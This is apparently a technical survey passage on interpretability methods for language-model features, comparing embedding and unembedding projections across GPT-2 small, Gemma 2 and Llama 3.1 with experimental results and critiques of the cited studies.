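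A possible reason is that GPT-2 small embeds and unembeds tokens with the same matrix, so an embedding left unchanged in the residual stream favours an immediate repeat of the same token, which is rare in real text. *Copy Suppression* says only that sharing the matrix may change how the model learns certain tasks.

Their remedy is the effective embedding. They switch off attention in the first layer, pass each token's embedding through the first MLP layer, and use the output in place of the original row of $W_E$:

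$$W_E^{\text{eff}}[v] = \text{MLP}_0\bigl(W_E[v]\bigr)$$

Multiplying this matrix by a later feature's encoder vector gives a new score for every token. The scores are still input-invariant because they depend only on the token. They include the first MLP layer's effect on the token but leave out attention and every MLP layer between the first one and the feature.

Dunefsky and colleagues get to a similar place in two steps. First, they take the virtual weights between the later feature and all the features of the first-layer transcoder, and pick out the strongest. They then compute the embedding projections of those first-layer features and read the tokens. A little algebra shows how this relates to the effective embedding. If the transcoder reproduces the first MLP layer well, then

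$$W_E^{\text{eff}}[v]\cdot e_j \;\approx\; \sum_i z_i(v)\,(d_i\cdot e_j) + \text{constant}$$

where $z_i(v)$ is the activation of first-layer feature $i$ on token $v$ alone. The effective embedding gives the whole sum, and so a single ranking of tokens. The two-step method looks at the largest values of $d_i\cdot e_j$ and then at the tokens likely to make $z_i(v)$ large. It ignores the many small terms, but it shows the intermediate features, which researchers can label separately.

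The first-layer features most strongly connected to feature 21046 in the layer-6 transcoder are 16382 and 5468. The top tokens for 16382 include "kowski", "chenko" and "owicz", while those for 5468 include "Burnett", "Hawkins" and "Johnston". Each list covers one family of names, so it takes both to suggest that the layer-6 feature has to do with surnames in general.

A strong connection matters only on texts where the earlier feature is active. When the researchers traced the layer-6 feature on one text, the largest contributions came from three first-layer features other than these two. To see how often this happens, they ranked earlier features by virtual weight and by average contribution over a dataset. For a layer-5 feature and the first-layer transcoder, the two rankings shared six of their top ten features and 22 of their top fifty. For a layer-8 feature and the layer-2 transcoder,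 they shared three of the top ten and seven of the top fifty, so most of the connections that looked strongest were not the ones that contributed most. Even three out of ten is far more than chance would produce with more than 20,000 features to choose from. But these are only two cases, both from the researchers' own investigations.

### A feature identified without its text

In a case study, researchers used both kinds of reading to work out that feature 355 in the layer-8 transcoder fires on semicolons in citations. The table separates the two.

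| Step | Finding | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Pick a text on which the feature fires strongly | Activation of 11.91 at position 37 | Activations |
| Trace the activation back | Contributions from positions 37, 36, 35 and 31 | Activations and weights together |
| Label the first-layer features at 37, 36 and 31 | Semicolons; years such as 1973 and 1971; an opening bracket | Weights (embedding projection) |
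| Label the layer-6 feature at 37 | Strongest connections to the same two semicolon features | Weights (two-step method) |
| Label the layer-6 feature at 35 | Surnames, through features 16382 and 5468 | Weights (two-step method) |
| Trace a second text | A similar pattern, plus a first-layer feature for "Accessed", "Retrieved", "Neuroscience" and "Springer" | Activations for the trace, weights for the label |
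| Read the strongest examples | Semicolons in academic citations | Activations and text |

All the labels came from weights, but the activations determined which features needed labels. The transcoders for the eight earlier layers have well over 100,000 features in total, and the trace narrowed these to a handful at four positions. The activations also supplied the order of the pieces (bracket, surname, year, semicolon), which the weights of feature 355 alone would not have given. That order made the word lists recognizable as a citation.

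The text also shows a small error in one of the labels. The citation begins "(Poeck, 1969;", with the year at position 36 and the semicolon at 37, so position 35 must be the comma. The researchers had labelled the layer-6 feature at position 35 as a surname feature, but here it fired on the comma after a surname, presumably because attention carried information about the name to the comma. The surname lists correctly showed what the feature is about, and the guess about citations still held, but anyone who read the lists as the tokens that trigger the feature would have been wrong about this text.

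The guess was also a little too narrow. In further examples, the team found that the feature fires, more weakly, on semicolons in brackets that are not citations. They had worked only from texts on which it fires strongly, and they suggest that tracing texts on which it fires weakly might have shown this.

### The rules and results of the blind studies

Dunefsky and colleagues designed these studies to avoid confirmation bias. A researcher who has already read a feature's strongest examples may notice only the connections that fit those examples, and may then credit the method with an explanation that came from them. The rules therefore let researchers refer to a text only by its number in the dataset. They may use its activations and attributions as long as its words stay hidden, as well as anything they can compute from weights, including embedding projections.

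Researchers can learn more about a text under these rules than it might seem. First-layer features tend to respond to single tokens, so knowing which ones fired at a position and reading their projections often comes close to reading the token itself. In the citation study, the researchers identified the semicolon, the year and the bracket this way. They therefore added a stricter version, the restricted blind study, which also forbids any information about which first-layer features were active on a text. Researchers can still trace activations through later layers, but they have to use virtual weights to get from there to tokens, as they did for the surname feature.

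The main text gives the number of blind studies as nine in one place and eight in another, with six of the eight restricted. The appendix table lists nine, two ordinary and seven restricted, with a result for each, so nine is the figure to use. Dunefsky and colleagues count five as successes, two as mostly successful and two as failures.

The researchers fully identified just over half of the nine features and got close on two more. That's impressive for a method that never shows the text, but the sample is small, all nine features come from one layer of one 12-layer model, and the researchers judged their own guesses. They also published a failed study in which they could not tell from the connections that a feature fires on economic statistics and had to read its strongest examples to find out. In another published study, of a feature that fires largely on the word "caught", tracing only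 the strongest paths missed part of the model's computation in one case.

None of the nine studies tests a reading from weights alone. Even the restricted ones start from texts on which the feature fired and use activations in the later layers. The studies show that labels from embedding projections are often good enough to use in further analysis when tracing has already identified the relevant features, but not how often the projection of a randomly chosen layer-8 feature would describe it correctly.

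### Two-digit numbers in the greater-than task

Completing "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" is a sharper test because *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) had already mapped the components GPT-2 small uses to do it. The interpretability company Goodfire later used the same task to test cross-layer transcoders on the same model, in *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, because the task's circuit is well understood.

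A bare embedding projection is unsuited to the layer-10 features that matter here, because they respond at the last token of the prompt, which is "17" whatever the starting year. The number that should affect them, "37", is two tokens earlier and reaches them through attention. For these features, Dunefsky and colleagues extended the two-step method through head 1 in layer 9, the attention head that carries the year forward. They took the ten first-layer features with the strongest input-invariant connections through that head and used those features' embedding projections to score each number. The scores estimate how strongly a layer-10 feature would respond if the head passed it that number.

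Dunefsky and colleagues report that two-digit numbers were almost always among the five highest-scoring tokens for these features. GPT-2's vocabulary has only 100 such tokens, so five tokens drawn at random would include one about 1% of the time. The researchers say they had not quite expected the result, since nothing restricts the calculation to numbers.

They then compared what features read with what they write, plotting two curves over the numbers 00 to 99 for each of the three features whose activations varied most across the 100 prompts. One curve showed each number's input score as a starting year, and the other showed how much the feature raises that number's score as the next token. Input scores were highest for numbers where the feature boosts the years that follow and suppresses the years before. For instance, a feature that responds to starting years around 40 would raise later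 years and lower earlier ones, as the task requires. The curves come from different weights, one from the encoder and the other from the decoder, so their agreement is better evidence than either curve alone.

However, the researchers found both these features and the attention head by running the model on prompts, not by reading the weights. Their scores also cover only the direct link from that head to layer 10. According to *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, the MLP in layer 10 relies mostly on the MLPs in layers 8 and 9, and the one in layer 9 relies mostly on layer 8 and on head 1 in layer 9. Some of the information about the year therefore reaches layer 10 by a longer path that the scores leave out.

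Feature 5315 did not fit the pattern. The researchers removed all but the most variable layer-10 features and measured how well the model still did the task. With fewer than 24 features, the model did better than with the same number of neurons. Adding feature 5315 as the 24th made performance drop sharply. This feature raises the scores of all the years by about the same amount, so it doesn't help the model tell later years from earlier ones.

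## What the unembedding projection computes, and why it is a poor guide to triggers

The unembedding projection takes a feature's decoder vector, $d_j$, and computes how much it raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. It describes the feature's output, whereas the embedding projection describes the input the feature responds to. Both projections produce a ranked list of tokens, so the unembedding list is easily mistaken for a list of triggers.

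### The direct effect on the next token

A feature that fires at strength $z_j$ adds $z_j d_j$ to the residual stream. Unless a later layer removes it, this vector is still one term of the final sum, which the model normalizes and multiplies by $W_U$. If $\sigma$ is the normalization divisor on that text, the feature's direct contribution to the next-token scores is

$$\frac{z_j}{\sigma}\,W_U^{\top} d_j$$

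Only $z_j$ and $\sigma$ depend on the text. To get one list per feature, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, apply the model's final normalization to the decoder vector alone:

$$w_j = W_U^{\top}\,\text{LayerNorm}(d_j)$$

The feature promotes the tokens with the highest scores in $w_j$ and suppresses those with the lowest. Dividing the vector by its own norm fixes its length, so the list ranks the tokens but doesn't show how large the effect is.

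A feature's effect on the odds of one token against another grows exponentially with its activation, because the softmax exponentiates the scores. Suppose a feature adds 1 more to the score of "week" than to the score of "house" for each unit of activation. An activation of 1 then multiplies the odds of "week" against "house" by $e \approx 2.7$, and an activation of 3 multiplies them by $e^3 \approx 20$.

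The formula does not include the encoder vector or the bias, so two features with the same decoder vector have identical unembedding projections, even if one fires on recipes and the other on tax law.

### From the logit lens to single features

The projection began as a way to read whole activation vectors. The logit lens, introduced in 2020, applies the final normalization and $W_U$ to the residual stream after a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers. The resulting scores show which next token the model seems to favour at that depth.

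*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens failed to produce plausible predictions for two families of open models, BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Even where the logit lens seemed to work, its outputs were hard to interpret because of what the paper calls representational drift, meaning that a model may represent the same feature differently at different layers. The experiments concerned whole activation vectors, but drift should affect a single decoder vector too. If later layers re-encode what an early feature writes, multiplying the early vector by $W_U$ misreads it, because $W_U$ is matched to the final layer's representation.

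In 2021 and 2022, Geva and colleagues extended the projection from whole activations to their parts. They described MLP layers as key-value memories. A neuron's input vector is the key, which matches certain texts, and its output vector is the value, which promotes certain concepts in the model's prediction. By 2024, researchers were applying the same projection to the decoder vectors of SAEs. For many features, a few related tokens stand out while most of the vocabulary scores near the middle. Other features slightly shift a large class of tokens, such as all those that begin without a space, and a list of the top ten can easily hide this.

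The key-value description already suggests why the projection says little about triggers. A memory is useful because the value can differ from the key.

### Features that fire on one thing and promote another

Gur-Arieh and colleagues open with a feature that fires mainly on sentences about competition in finance and business. It promotes the concept of war, which helps the model write phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Someone who saw only the unembedding projection would probably label it a feature for military conflict and look for it in the wrong texts.

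The blog version of *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* gives a second case, feature 5635 in an SAE on the layer-19 MLP of Gemma 2 2B. The inputs that activate it most are "Inauguration", "Election", "Race", "funeral" and "opening", while the tokens it promotes are "week", "weekend", "day", "month" and "year". It fires on events and promotes words that can follow them, as in "election year" or "inauguration day".

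Common word pairs produce the same mismatch on a smaller scale. Golimblevskaia and colleagues found that many token-based features in layer 21 of Gemma 2 2B link a word to its usual successor, as in "apologize for" and "will be". Such a feature might fire on "apologize" and promote "for", and a reader who saw only "for" would have little reason to guess "apologize".

Feature L21F91, from the same layer, fires on "on" and certain verbs and helps produce "the basis of". The projection would be a weak tool even for finding this effect, because the phrase is several tokens long and the projection scores one token at a time. In one of the team's examples, the input ends at "is proposed", and the model writes a new sentence that reaches "based on" only after several other words. CircuitLens finds such phrases by computing the feature's contribution to each generated token $y$:

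$$z_j\,\bigl(d_j^{\top} J\, W_U[:,y]\bigr)$$

Here $J$ is the Jacobian from the feature's layer to the final residual stream, as used in attribution graphs. If $J$ is the identity, the expression reduces to the unembedding projection scaled by the feature's activation.

Inferring a feature's effects from its triggers is no more reliable than inferring its triggers from the tokens it promotes. In 2023, OpenAI built the first pipeline that used a language model to describe neurons in bulk. GPT-4 described GPT-2's neurons from the texts that activated them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite a later test by Huang and colleagues, who found that the neurons had no causal influence on the concepts named in their descriptions.

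### One test for inputs and another for outputs

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared several ways of writing the two kinds of description on four language models to measure how far the descriptions diverge. They sampled 4,160 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B, 2,560 from Llama 3.1 8B and 2,880 from GPT-2 small, taking 40 per layer from each SAE. The SAEs represent either the residual stream or the output of an MLP layer. They also sampled 2,560 ordinary MLP neurons, 80 per layer, from the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B.

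GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions, working from different evidence for each method:

- MaxAct gives it the texts on which the feature fires most strongly. For the Llama neurons there is also MaxAct++, which generates several descriptions and keeps the best.
- VocabProj gives it the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens in the unembedding projection.
- TokenChange clamps the feature to a high value while the model reads 32 random passages, and gives it the tokens whose scores changed most.
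- The ensembles combine these. A raw ensemble pools the evidence before GPT-4o mini writes a description, while a concatenated ensemble joins the finished descriptions.

In the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro reads a description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passes if the feature's highest activation in each sentence is greater, on average, for the first five than for the other five.

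In the output test, the model continues three neutral openings, such as "I think", while the researchers force the feature to four strengths. They do the same with two random features. GPT-4o mini then receives the description and all three sets of continuations and must pick the set that matches the description. Random guessing would score one third.

The input test has no such fixed baseline. A description fails if the feature fires on none of the ten sentences, because a tie at zero counts as a failure. A meaningless description would therefore score close to zero for an SAE feature that rarely fires, but would pass about half the time for a neuron that is active on most text. This probably explains part of the gap between the scores of neurons and SAE features, so comparisons are safer within a column than across columns.

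### What the scores show

The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed each test, with the input test first and the output test second. The 95% margins are about 1 to 3 points.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B, residual SAE | Gemma 2 2B, MLP SAE | Llama 3.1 8B, residual SAE | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxAct | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.4 / 35.1 | 30.3 / 71.8 | 85.6 / 36.9 |
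| MaxAct++ | – | – | – | 89.8 / 39.0 |
| VocabProj | 50.1 / 56.5 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 71.2 / 45.8 |
| TokenChange | 44.7 / 54.9 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 74.0 / 43.8 |
| MaxAct and VocabProj, raw | 66.9 / 52.0 | 56.6 / 38.6 | 36.9 / 68.9 | 86.7 / 40.7 |
| VocabProj and TokenChange, raw | 53.1 / 63.0 | 24.3 / 46.6 | 20.9 / 67.4 | 72.4 / 44.3 |
| All three, raw | 66.6 / 64.9 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 86.2 / 41.8 |
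| All three, concatenated | 57.7 / 66.9 | 31.6 / 49.9 | 28.5 / 75.4 | 84.9 / 44.6 |

On the input test, VocabProj scores 6.5 to 29.5 points lower than MaxAct, depending on the column. It also scores lower on the remaining SAEs. For MLP features in GPT-2 small, MaxAct scores 39.7 and VocabProj 6.3.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues' results only partly support their claim that output-based methods do better on the output test. VocabProj leads MaxAct by 7.3 points on Gemma's residual features and by 8.9 on the Llama neurons. On Gemma's MLP features, its lead is only 2.1 points, within the margins of error, and MaxAct's score of 35.1 is barely above chance. On Llama's residual features, MaxAct leads by 7.6 points. The evidence that the projection is a poor guide to triggers is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is a good guide to effects.

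Adding the projected tokens to the strongest examples raises the input score in all four columns, by about 10 points for Gemma's residual features and 1 for the neurons. So the tokens do carry some information about triggers that an explainer model can use alongside real texts. Some of the gain may come from the descriptions being longer, which the researchers suggest gives Gemini more ideas to write about, and so more chances that some token in its sentences will activate the feature.

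The clearest trend across layers is on the output test, where VocabProj does worse in early layers and gradually improves with depth. This makes sense if later layers transform what an early feature writes. MLP features also do worse on this test than residual features, and the researchers suggest that each MLP layer changes the residual stream only gradually, making its features harder to steer.

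The output test uses a language model as judge, so three graduate students also did the test by hand for 100 features. A statistical comparison of their answers with the model's supported using the model in their place. Separately, six students rated descriptions of 100 Gemma features directly. MaxAct again did better on inputs, and the combined method did best on both inputs and outputs. VocabProj did slightly worse on outputs than in the automated test.

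The projection has the advantage of needing very little compute. For all MLP features in Gemma 2 2B, the researchers estimate that VocabProj takes about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ arithmetic operations, while MaxAct takes $3.9 \times 10^{16}$ on a small sample of text. MaxAct therefore needs about 140 times as many operations, and many millions of times as many if it processes a collection the size of a training set.

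### Encoder or decoder, embedding or unembedding

VocabProj multiplies the decoder vector by the unembedding matrix, but a researcher could instead use the encoder vector, the embedding matrix or both. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried all four combinations on the input test before choosing one. Each entry below is the share of descriptions that passed the test.

| Vector and matrix | Gemma 2 2B (52 features) | Llama 3.1 8B (64 features) | GPT-2 small (24 features) |
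|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder, unembedding | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Encoder, unembedding | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Decoder, embedding | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Encoder, embedding | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.21 |

The embedding projection, in the last row, is the combination that should identify triggers. Yet on a test about triggers, it came last in two of the models and second to last in the third.

This is weaker evidence against the embedding projection than it seems. The samples are small, so the uncertainty is large. The 95% interval for the decoder and unembedding combination in Gemma, for example, is 0.31 to 0.58. Half of the SAEs also represent the output of an MLP layer. The token's embedding is not a term in that output, so the dot product of such an SAE's encoder vector with $W_E$ corresponds to no part of the feature's input. A transcoder's encoder takes its input from the stream before the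 MLP, where the embedding is present. Finally, the test scores a theme that GPT-4o mini found in the list. An encoder vector that tilts away from its neighbours may produce a messier list, and so a vaguer theme, even if its top tokens do activate the feature.

The researchers compared the two matrices in a larger test that used only the decoder vector. The unembedding matrix scored 0.41 against 0.37 for the embedding matrix on 260 Gemma features, 0.14 against 0.12 on 320 Llama features, and 0.20 against 0.13 on 120 GPT-2 features. They concluded that the unembedding works better, but the intervals overlap in all three models. Gemma and GPT-2 small also have tied embeddings, meaning the two matrices hold the same numbers, so any difference there must come from how the researchers handled normalization or from randomness in the language models that write and test the descriptions. In Llama,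 the score for the same combination fell from 0.27 in the small sample to 0.14 in the larger one, which gives some idea of the size of the noise.

### When promoted tokens are also triggers

For some features the two lists do agree. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions of 100 Gemma features by hand:

| Relation | Share | Example: fires on | Example: promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
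| Similar | 41% | Genres of storytelling, such as horror and fantasy | The same genres |
| Composition (the two combine into a fuller account) | 23% | Political events and milestones | Weeks, weekends and months |
| Abstraction (promoted tokens are more general) | 23% | Bird species and wildlife | Birdwatching |
| Different | 13% | Notable places and organizations | Self-reflection and generalization |

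The 41% covers only descriptions that had passed both tests, so it probably overstates how often the lists match in general. The selection also shows how lenient the input test is. The second example, feature 5635, fires on "Election" and promotes "week". A description about scheduling and planning could pass the test without naming any of the words the feature fires on, because sentences about schedules tend to mention events.

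The unembedding projection is most likely to name a feature's triggers when the feature comes from the residual stream. An SAE trained there reconstructs the stream, which still contains much of what the model has read. In an early layer, a feature for one token can have a decoder vector close to that token's embedding, and with tied embeddings the projection then ranks that token near the top. In later layers, the top tokens for topical features can match their triggers because a text about birds usually continues with more words about birds. An MLP layer's output, by contrast, is what the layer adds in response to its input, such as "week" after "Election". This is consistent with the scores on Gemma, where VocabProj reaches 50.1 on the input test for residual features, close to MaxAct's 56.6, but drops to 20.9 for MLP features, while MaxAct stays at 50.4.

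The researchers also used promoted tokens to find inputs for dead features, which are features that did not fire on any text in a given sample. Up to 29% of the features in some of the Gemma SAEs were dead. The team took 1,850 features listed as dead on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes data on features, and created about 1,600 short prompts for each. Gemini wrote 150 of these as sentences based on descriptions of what the feature promotes. The other 1,450 were strings of tokens that the projection or TokenChange ranked highest or lowest.

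Among the residual features, 491 activated on at least one prompt, compared with only 85 of the MLP features. The team reports these as 62% and 9.1%. If the sample was split equally between the two kinds, as the paper says, 491 would be 53%, but the contrast is large either way. For 423 of these 576 features, the successful prompt was a single token after the marker that opens a text. At least 338 of the 423 must be residual features, because only 85 MLP features activated on any prompt. So for more than a third of the dead residual features, some token at one end of an output list was also a trigger, at least in isolation.

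One revived feature, number 64628 in layer 23, promotes words about games and players. It fired on a sentence about "Player Agency" and branching narratives, and forcing it to a high value made the model write about games.

The experiment has no control, since the researchers do not report how many features would have fired on 1,600 prompts made from unrelated tokens. This matters because a feature counts if it fires on just one prompt. Some of the features may also fire too rarely to show up in the sample that Neuronpedia uses to describe features, which has 3.2 million tokens (25,000 sequences of 128). Paulo and colleagues found that the share of features that never fire depends heavily on the text. The result is still useful, since a list of promoted tokens is an easy place to start looking for triggers when there are no activating examples.

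### Effects that the projection cannot show

The projection is also an incomplete description of a feature's output. It follows only the direct path from the decoder vector to $W_U$, so it misses any effect the feature has through later layers. Hanna and Ameisen's "accountant" features influenced the choice between "a" and "an" mainly through other features, and projecting their own decoder vectors could not reveal that. Golimblevskaia and colleagues found that features in early layers of Gemma 2 2B rarely contribute directly to the words the model generates. When they do, the effect usually reaches only the token immediately after the one on which the feature fired. The top tokens listed for an early feature may therefore be noise, and readers cannot tell this from the list.

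TokenChange includes these indirect effects because it runs the whole model with the feature forced on. If they were large, it should do clearly better than VocabProj on the output test. It does on Llama's residual features (72.0 against 64.2), but in the other three columns of the table the two methods are within about 3 points of each other, and each scores higher at least once. Either most of the effect visible in the next few words is direct, or the test is too noisy to detect the rest. The researchers call the test fairly noisy.

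Other features have no natural expression in tokens. Gur-Arieh and colleagues mention positional features, which track where in a text the model is. The projection still returns a ranked list of tokens for such a feature, because any set of scores can be ranked. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also did not separate promotion from suppression, and a description built from both ends of the list can confuse a feature that encourages a topic with one that discourages it.

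The projection can also be nearly flat for a feature with a real effect on the prediction. Some directions may have a dot product close to zero with every token's column of $W_U$. A feature that writes along such a direction adds almost nothing to any score directly, but it makes the final vector longer, so normalization divides the vector by a larger number, which changes the scores.

Suppose the final vector has length 3 and lies entirely in directions that $W_U$ reads, and a feature adds a vector of length 4 in a perpendicular direction that $W_U$ does not read. The total length rises from 3 to 5, so RMSNorm shrinks every score to $3/5$ of its value. If the top token's score was 3 above the runner-up's, the gap falls to 1.8, and the odds in the top token's favour drop from about 20 to 1 to about 6 to 1. The feature has made the model less confident without favouring any token, and its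 projection would consist of tiny differences in no meaningful order. Normalizing the decoder vector before the projection does not help, because that changes only the vector's length, not its direction.

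## In which layers and models projections carry information

Liu and Deng computed both projections for the SAE features of three models to measure how often a projection's top tokens are related. The SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and 9B come from *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) and cover every layer of both models. The SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B come from a similar collection, Llama Scope. All of them read the residual stream, whereas half of Gur-Arieh and colleagues' comparison of variants used SAEs on MLP outputs.

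### Three tests for a coherent list

Liu and Deng tried 23 measures of whether a list looks meaningful and kept three that overlap only moderately:

- Spelling similarity. For two tokens, count the single-character edits that turn one into the other, divide by the length of the longer token, and subtract from 1. "http" and "https" score 0.8. The test averages this over all 45 pairs among the top ten tokens.
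- Embedding similarity. This is the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of the same ten tokens.
- Entropy. A softmax turns the top 100 scores into probabilities $p_i$, and the test computes $-\sum p_i \ln p_i$. The result is 0 if one token takes everything and $\ln 100 \approx 4.605$ if all 100 are equal, so a low value means that a few tokens stand out.

A feature counts as semantic if it meets the cut-off on all three measures. The measures have no natural cut-offs, so Liu and Deng set each cut-off at the measure's median in a single calibration layer and used the same values for every other layer.

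| Projection | Model | Calibration layer | Spelling, at least | Embedding, at least | Entropy, at most | Mean pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unembedding | Gemma 2 2B | 16 | 0.157 | 0.292 | 0.612 | 24.0% |
| Unembedding | Gemma 2 9B | 27 | 0.195 | 0.332 | 0.550 | 25.6% |
| Unembedding | Llama-3.1-8B | 20 | 0.154 | 0.092 | 2.911 | 20.8% |
| Embedding | Gemma 2 2B | 3 | 0.149 | 0.282 | 4.6048 | 24.7% |
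| Embedding | Gemma 2 9B | 6 | 0.153 | 0.348 | 4.6050 | 25.2% |
| Embedding | Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 0.144 | 0.028 | 4.5976 | 8.9% |

The cut-offs are medians at the calibration layer, so half of the features there pass each test by definition. The share passing all three would be one in eight if the tests were independent and one half if they always agreed. A pass rate of about a quarter therefore reflects the choice of the median as much as anything about Gemma. For the unembedding projection in Gemma 2 9B, the rate rises to 50.5% with cut-offs at the 25th percentile and falls to 10.0% with cut-offs at the 75th.

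The spelling test also favours lists built around one word. Suppose five of the ten tokens are close variants that score 0.8 with one another, and all other pairs score 0. The average over the 45 pairs is $10 \times 0.8 / 45 \approx 0.18$, enough to pass in Gemma 2 2B but not quite in 9B. One feature that passes in layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B lists "trusted", "Trust", "distrust" and "mistrust". Another lists "Ex", "EX", "exh" and "exc", which share some letters but no obvious meaning. A list of colours could fail despite having a clear theme.

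For embedding projections, the entropy cut-offs are almost equal to the maximum of 4.605. Liu and Deng normalize the decoder vector before projecting it, but not the encoder vector. The encoder vector's raw dot products with the embeddings are small, so their softmax is nearly flat. The test still splits features at the median, but passing it is not evidence that a few tokens dominate the embedding projection.

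### What the judge and the ablations checked

To check the classification, Liu and Deng gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct the top five tokens of each sampled feature and asked whether the tokens expressed one coherent meaning. For each combination of model and projection, they sampled eight layers, taking 1,000 features per layer that passed all three tests and 1,000 that failed all three. Llama's answers matched the test results on 90% to 94% of features. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.83.

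The sample leaves out every feature that passed one or two tests, where disagreement is most likely. On Llama's embedding projection, the judge rejected almost none of the tests' negative verdicts but about 20% of the positive ones. More important for finding triggers, the judge saw the same kind of list that the tests had scored, so its agreement confirms that the tokens belong together, but it had no information about when the feature fires.

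The ablation experiment does require running the model. For 100 semantic features per layer, Liu and Deng took the text on which each feature fires most strongly, cut it off where the feature fires, and subtracted the feature's contribution from the residual stream. They then measured the change in the next-token score of the top token in the feature's unembedding projection. For comparison, they removed a feature that had failed all three tests but fired at the same position and had a decoder vector of similar length.

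Across eight layers of Gemma 2 9B and eight of Llama-3.1-8B, removing the semantic feature changed the score by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, while removing the comparison feature changed it by 0.02 to 0.13. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs.

Part of this gap follows from the design, because both features are measured on a token that the semantic feature was already known to point towards, and the comparison feature had no reason to affect it. The experiment does show that later layers don't cancel what the semantic feature writes. This is informative for layer 5 of Gemma 2 9B, where the median change was 1.4 with more than 30 layers still to come. It is less surprising for layer 40, where the change was 7.1 and almost no layers remain.

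Subtracting a feature's contribution tests what the feature writes, but Liu and Deng acknowledge that it can't test what makes the feature fire. They rely on the judge for the embedding projection, so neither check shows that a feature fires on the tokens its embedding projection lists.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features*, give features in Gemma 2 residual-stream SAEs two scores. The input score measures how well a feature's activations match the top tokens of its unembedding projection, and the output score measures how well those tokens match its effect on generated text. Features with high output scores were much better for steering the model towards a concept, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they looked relevant to the concept. A coherent list of top tokens can therefore belong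 to a feature that detects those tokens or to one that makes the model produce them.

### A U-shape in Gemma and a split in Llama

Changing the cut-offs changes the pass rates but has little effect on their pattern across layers. For the unembedding projection, moving the cut-offs anywhere between the 25th and 75th percentile leaves the ranking of layers almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of at least 0.95 with the original ranking. The embedding projection is more sensitive, and for Gemma 2 2B the correlation drops to 0.72 over the same range.

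In both Gemma models, the pass rate is high in the first layers, falls in the middle and rises again towards the end, and the pattern is almost the same for both projections. In Llama, the embedding projection starts with an exceptionally high pass rate, which becomes negligible after the first third of the model, while the unembedding projection starts near zero and climbs to over 50% in the final layer. Around layer 11, each projection gives a coherent list for less than 1% of features.

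A possible explanation is that the residual stream holds different information at different depths. In the first layers, most of the stream is still the embedding of the current token, so an SAE trained to reconstruct it learns features that point towards particular embeddings, and multiplying those features by $W_E$ recovers the tokens. By the last layers, multiplying the stream by $W_U$ has to give the right scores for the next token, so features point towards the tokens about to come next. In the middle layers, the stream mainly holds intermediate results, which neither matrix was trained to decode.

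In Llama, the embedding matrix is informative only in early layers and the unembedding matrix only in late layers. Gemma uses the same matrix for both, so either projection can be informative at both ends of the model, provided that a feature's encoder and decoder vectors are similar. Liu and Deng found that the cosine similarity between these vectors averages about 0.8 across layers in Gemma 2 9B, with a dip to about 0.55 in early layers. In the Llama SAEs, they found it substantially lower in all layers.

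To see what 0.8 implies, scale both vectors to length 1. The encoder vector is then $e = 0.8\,d + 0.6\,r$, where $d$ is the decoder vector and $r$ is a unit vector perpendicular to it. With tied embeddings, a token's score in the embedding projection is

$$e\cdot W_E[v] = 0.8\,(d\cdot W_E[v]) + 0.6\,(r\cdot W_E[v])$$

Ignoring normalization, the first term is 0.8 times the token's unembedding score. This term is large for tokens near the top of the unembedding list, so many of them will also rank highly in the embedding projection. At a similarity of 0.55, the weights become 0.55 and about 0.84, and the lists can differ more.

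In the late layers of a tied model, embedding projections can therefore mislead anyone looking for triggers. For example, if a feature fires on "apologize" and promotes "for", its encoder may well detect the part of the stream that already favours "for" as the next token. With tied embeddings, that direction is also the embedding of "for", so the embedding projection lists "for" as though it were a trigger. Llama's late features show almost no coherent connection to input embeddings, which supports this reading. The coherent lists on the right-hand side of Gemma's U probably contain predictions, whichever projection produced them.

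### What tying does to the embedding matrix

Training can also leave a tied matrix, which serves as both input and output embedding, closer to an output matrix than to an input matrix. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) compares two training runs of OLMo-1B, one with tied embeddings and one without. The researchers fitted a linear map from each untied matrix to the tied one, then measured the average cosine similarity between vectors for the same token. It was 0.719 for the output matrix and 0.525 for the input matrix. The same comparison between GPT-Neo (tied) and Pythia (untied) gave 0.637 for the output matrix and 0.507 for the input matrix.

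Their explanation is that the output layer sits next to the training loss and sends much larger gradients to the shared matrix early in training. In support of this, increasing the gradients from the input side reduced the bias. The two OLMo runs used different versions of the training data, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled. Still, it suggests that an embedding projection in a tied model compares the encoder vector with rows that training shaped mostly for scoring next tokens. Two tokens may be close together in that matrix because they can fill the same gap in a sentence.

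The same experiments help explain why projecting with the wrong matrix is uninformative in an untied model. Without a fitted map between them, the input and output vectors for the same token had an average cosine similarity of 0.012 in the untied OLMo-1B and about zero in Pythia, so a feature that points at a token's input embedding would get almost no score for that token from $W_U$. This would account for the near-zero pass rate of Llama's unembedding projection in early layers, though Lopardo and colleagues didn't measure Llama.

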